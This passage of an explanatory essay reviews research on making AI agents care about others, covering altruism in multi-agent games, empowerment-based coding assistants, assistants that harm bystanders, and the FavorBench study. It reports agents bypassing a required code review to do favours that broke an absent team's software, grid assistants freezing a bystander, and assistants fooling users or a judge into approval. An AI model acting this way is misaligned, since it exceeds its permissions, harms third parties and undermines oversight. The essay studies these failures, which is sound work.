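Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a written task, and another model would judge whether the conversation completed it. This could remove an incentive behind the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, because the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user into approving of a failure, though it would still gain by fooling the judge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) partly follows this approach.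 Its assistants train in simulation on requests that deliberately omit details, and people then test them for the quality of the result and the burden of the conversation.

### Rewarding an agent for other players' payoffs

Byrnes argued that an agent won't develop concern for others unless its reward function includes that concern. McKee and colleagues included it in their 2020 study through the penalty for missing a target angle. Groups of five agents played one of two games. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so taking the last apple in a patch destroys the patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing directly.

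The table shows each population's total reward, with a measure of equality in brackets. An equality of 1 means every agent earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

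In a mixed population, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple alone. They passed up immediate reward in ways that benefited the group, and a high score in Overcooked isn't evidence that an agent will do that. Evidently, rewarding agents for concern works better than expecting it to emerge from teamwork.

Groups of pure altruists earned large total rewards, but the rewards were unexpectedly unequal. Even when every agent acts for the others' benefit, some still have to eat the apples. Most agents settled into supporting the group while a few collected nearly all the reward. Groups with a mixture of orientations avoided much of this inequality.

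The penalty is also an imperfect stand-in for concern. An agent that earns as much as the others can move its angle from 45° towards 90° either by helping them or by earning less itself, which may help nobody. Each population trained and played in only one game, so the study doesn't show whether an agent that learned to clean the river would also leave the last apple unpicked in another game.

### Giving the person more control

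Both approaches need some measure of what the other party wants. Empowerment avoids this by measuring how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If someone is equally likely to go through either of two doors that lead to different rooms, the choice determines where the person ends up, and their empowerment is 1 bit. If an agent rearranges the corridors so that both doors lead to the same room, empowerment falls to zero. In general, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about those states.

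*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little control over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. To find that point, the method uses a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of existing code, then multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If four pieces have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the product is 0.36 after the third piece and 0.036 after the fourth. With a threshold of about 0.06, the setting in the user study, the assistant would learn to write three pieces and stop.

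Eighteen programmers tried this empowering assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. When asked which they would rather use, they chose the empowering assistant 78% of the time. It made fewer suggestions than the ordinary one (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used only short competitive programming problems. Ellis and colleagues had trained the assistant on solutions written by another language model, without any feedback from people.

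This assistant leaves decisions to the programmer, which many people would call respectful, but it learned to do so by copying predictable text and never had to consider whether the programmer wanted to make those decisions. People don't always want more control. An agent that maximised empowerment would probably open the storeroom door even for a partner who had gone in for quiet, because an open door gives the partner more options. Ellis and colleagues also point out that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it seek power in general.

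### Helping one person at another's expense

These methods make a person's interests part of the objective, so the agent has a reason to help even where the person and the agent share no score. An interest that nobody puts into the objective still counts for nothing. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant learns to help somebody else. They measured

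harm = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

added up over an episode. The user and the bystander were simple programs that walked towards their own goals on a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes in the way. Some assistants earned reward for the user's empowerment and others for helping the user reach a goal. Neither reward included the bystander. The table shows how often the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

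| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants in the 96% group treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The calculation of the user's empowerment already included random movement by the bystander, which may be why the other assistants had less reason to freeze it.

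The percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one example, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was because moving it would not help the user. The measure counts this inaction as harm because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. It would not count as harm if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. Standing on someone's goal or freezing them is harmful by either standard.

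Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained only for the user had harmed the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward as a result. Somebody has to decide how much the bystander should count, and Yang and colleagues gave both the same weight. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each could do. In these experiments, training an assistant only for the user did not produce concern for the bystander, so the researchers had to add that concern to the reward.

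### Favours that harm an absent team

Language models may already be inclined to help others without a reward for it, but that help can also go against someone else's interests. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only the files it owned and had instructions to send other changes to a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, one agent often needed a change to a file that the other owned. The owner could make the change, but only by bypassing the review. The agents had no shared reward, and the owner never needed a favour in return.

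At least one agent did such a favour in 58.8% of runs on FavorBench, the researchers' own set of tasks, and in 95% of runs on tasks adapted from real software projects. In about half of the FavorBench favours, an owner volunteered after seeing a request meant for the reviewer. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, although a safe alternative always existed. On those tasks, 43.7% of completed favours harmed the absent team. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, whichever warm-up tasks it was given, while the other three models did so in 25% to 75.2% of theirs.

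The owners received nothing for helping, so the favours look more prosocial than anything in Overcooked, but they required very little of the owner. Choudhury and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna by limiting how many turns the owner had for each task. With 15 turns, the model did favours on 86% of tasks. This fell to 43% with eight turns and to zero with four. Four turns were still enough to help, since an explicit instruction to do so raised the rate to 87%. The model seems to have helped less without being asked once helping competed with its own work.

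By default, the agents did not know that their changes had broken anything, so the harm doesn't prove that they were indifferent. When an automatic check traced each failure to the code that caused it, the share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the agents did more favours than before. A penalty for harm reduced the share to 24.1% but also made favours less common. The agents may have given the absent team some weight once they knew about the harm, or they may have treated a failed check as one more bug to avoid.

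Instructions worked better when they limited the helper. When GPT-6-Luna was told to send requests only to the reviewer, favours still occurred on 61% of tasks because owners could see the requests and acted on them. Telling each agent to edit only what its own task required ended the favours, and the owners still completed all their own tasks. That rule protects the absent team even if no agent cares about that team, but it also forbids favours that would have harmed nobody.
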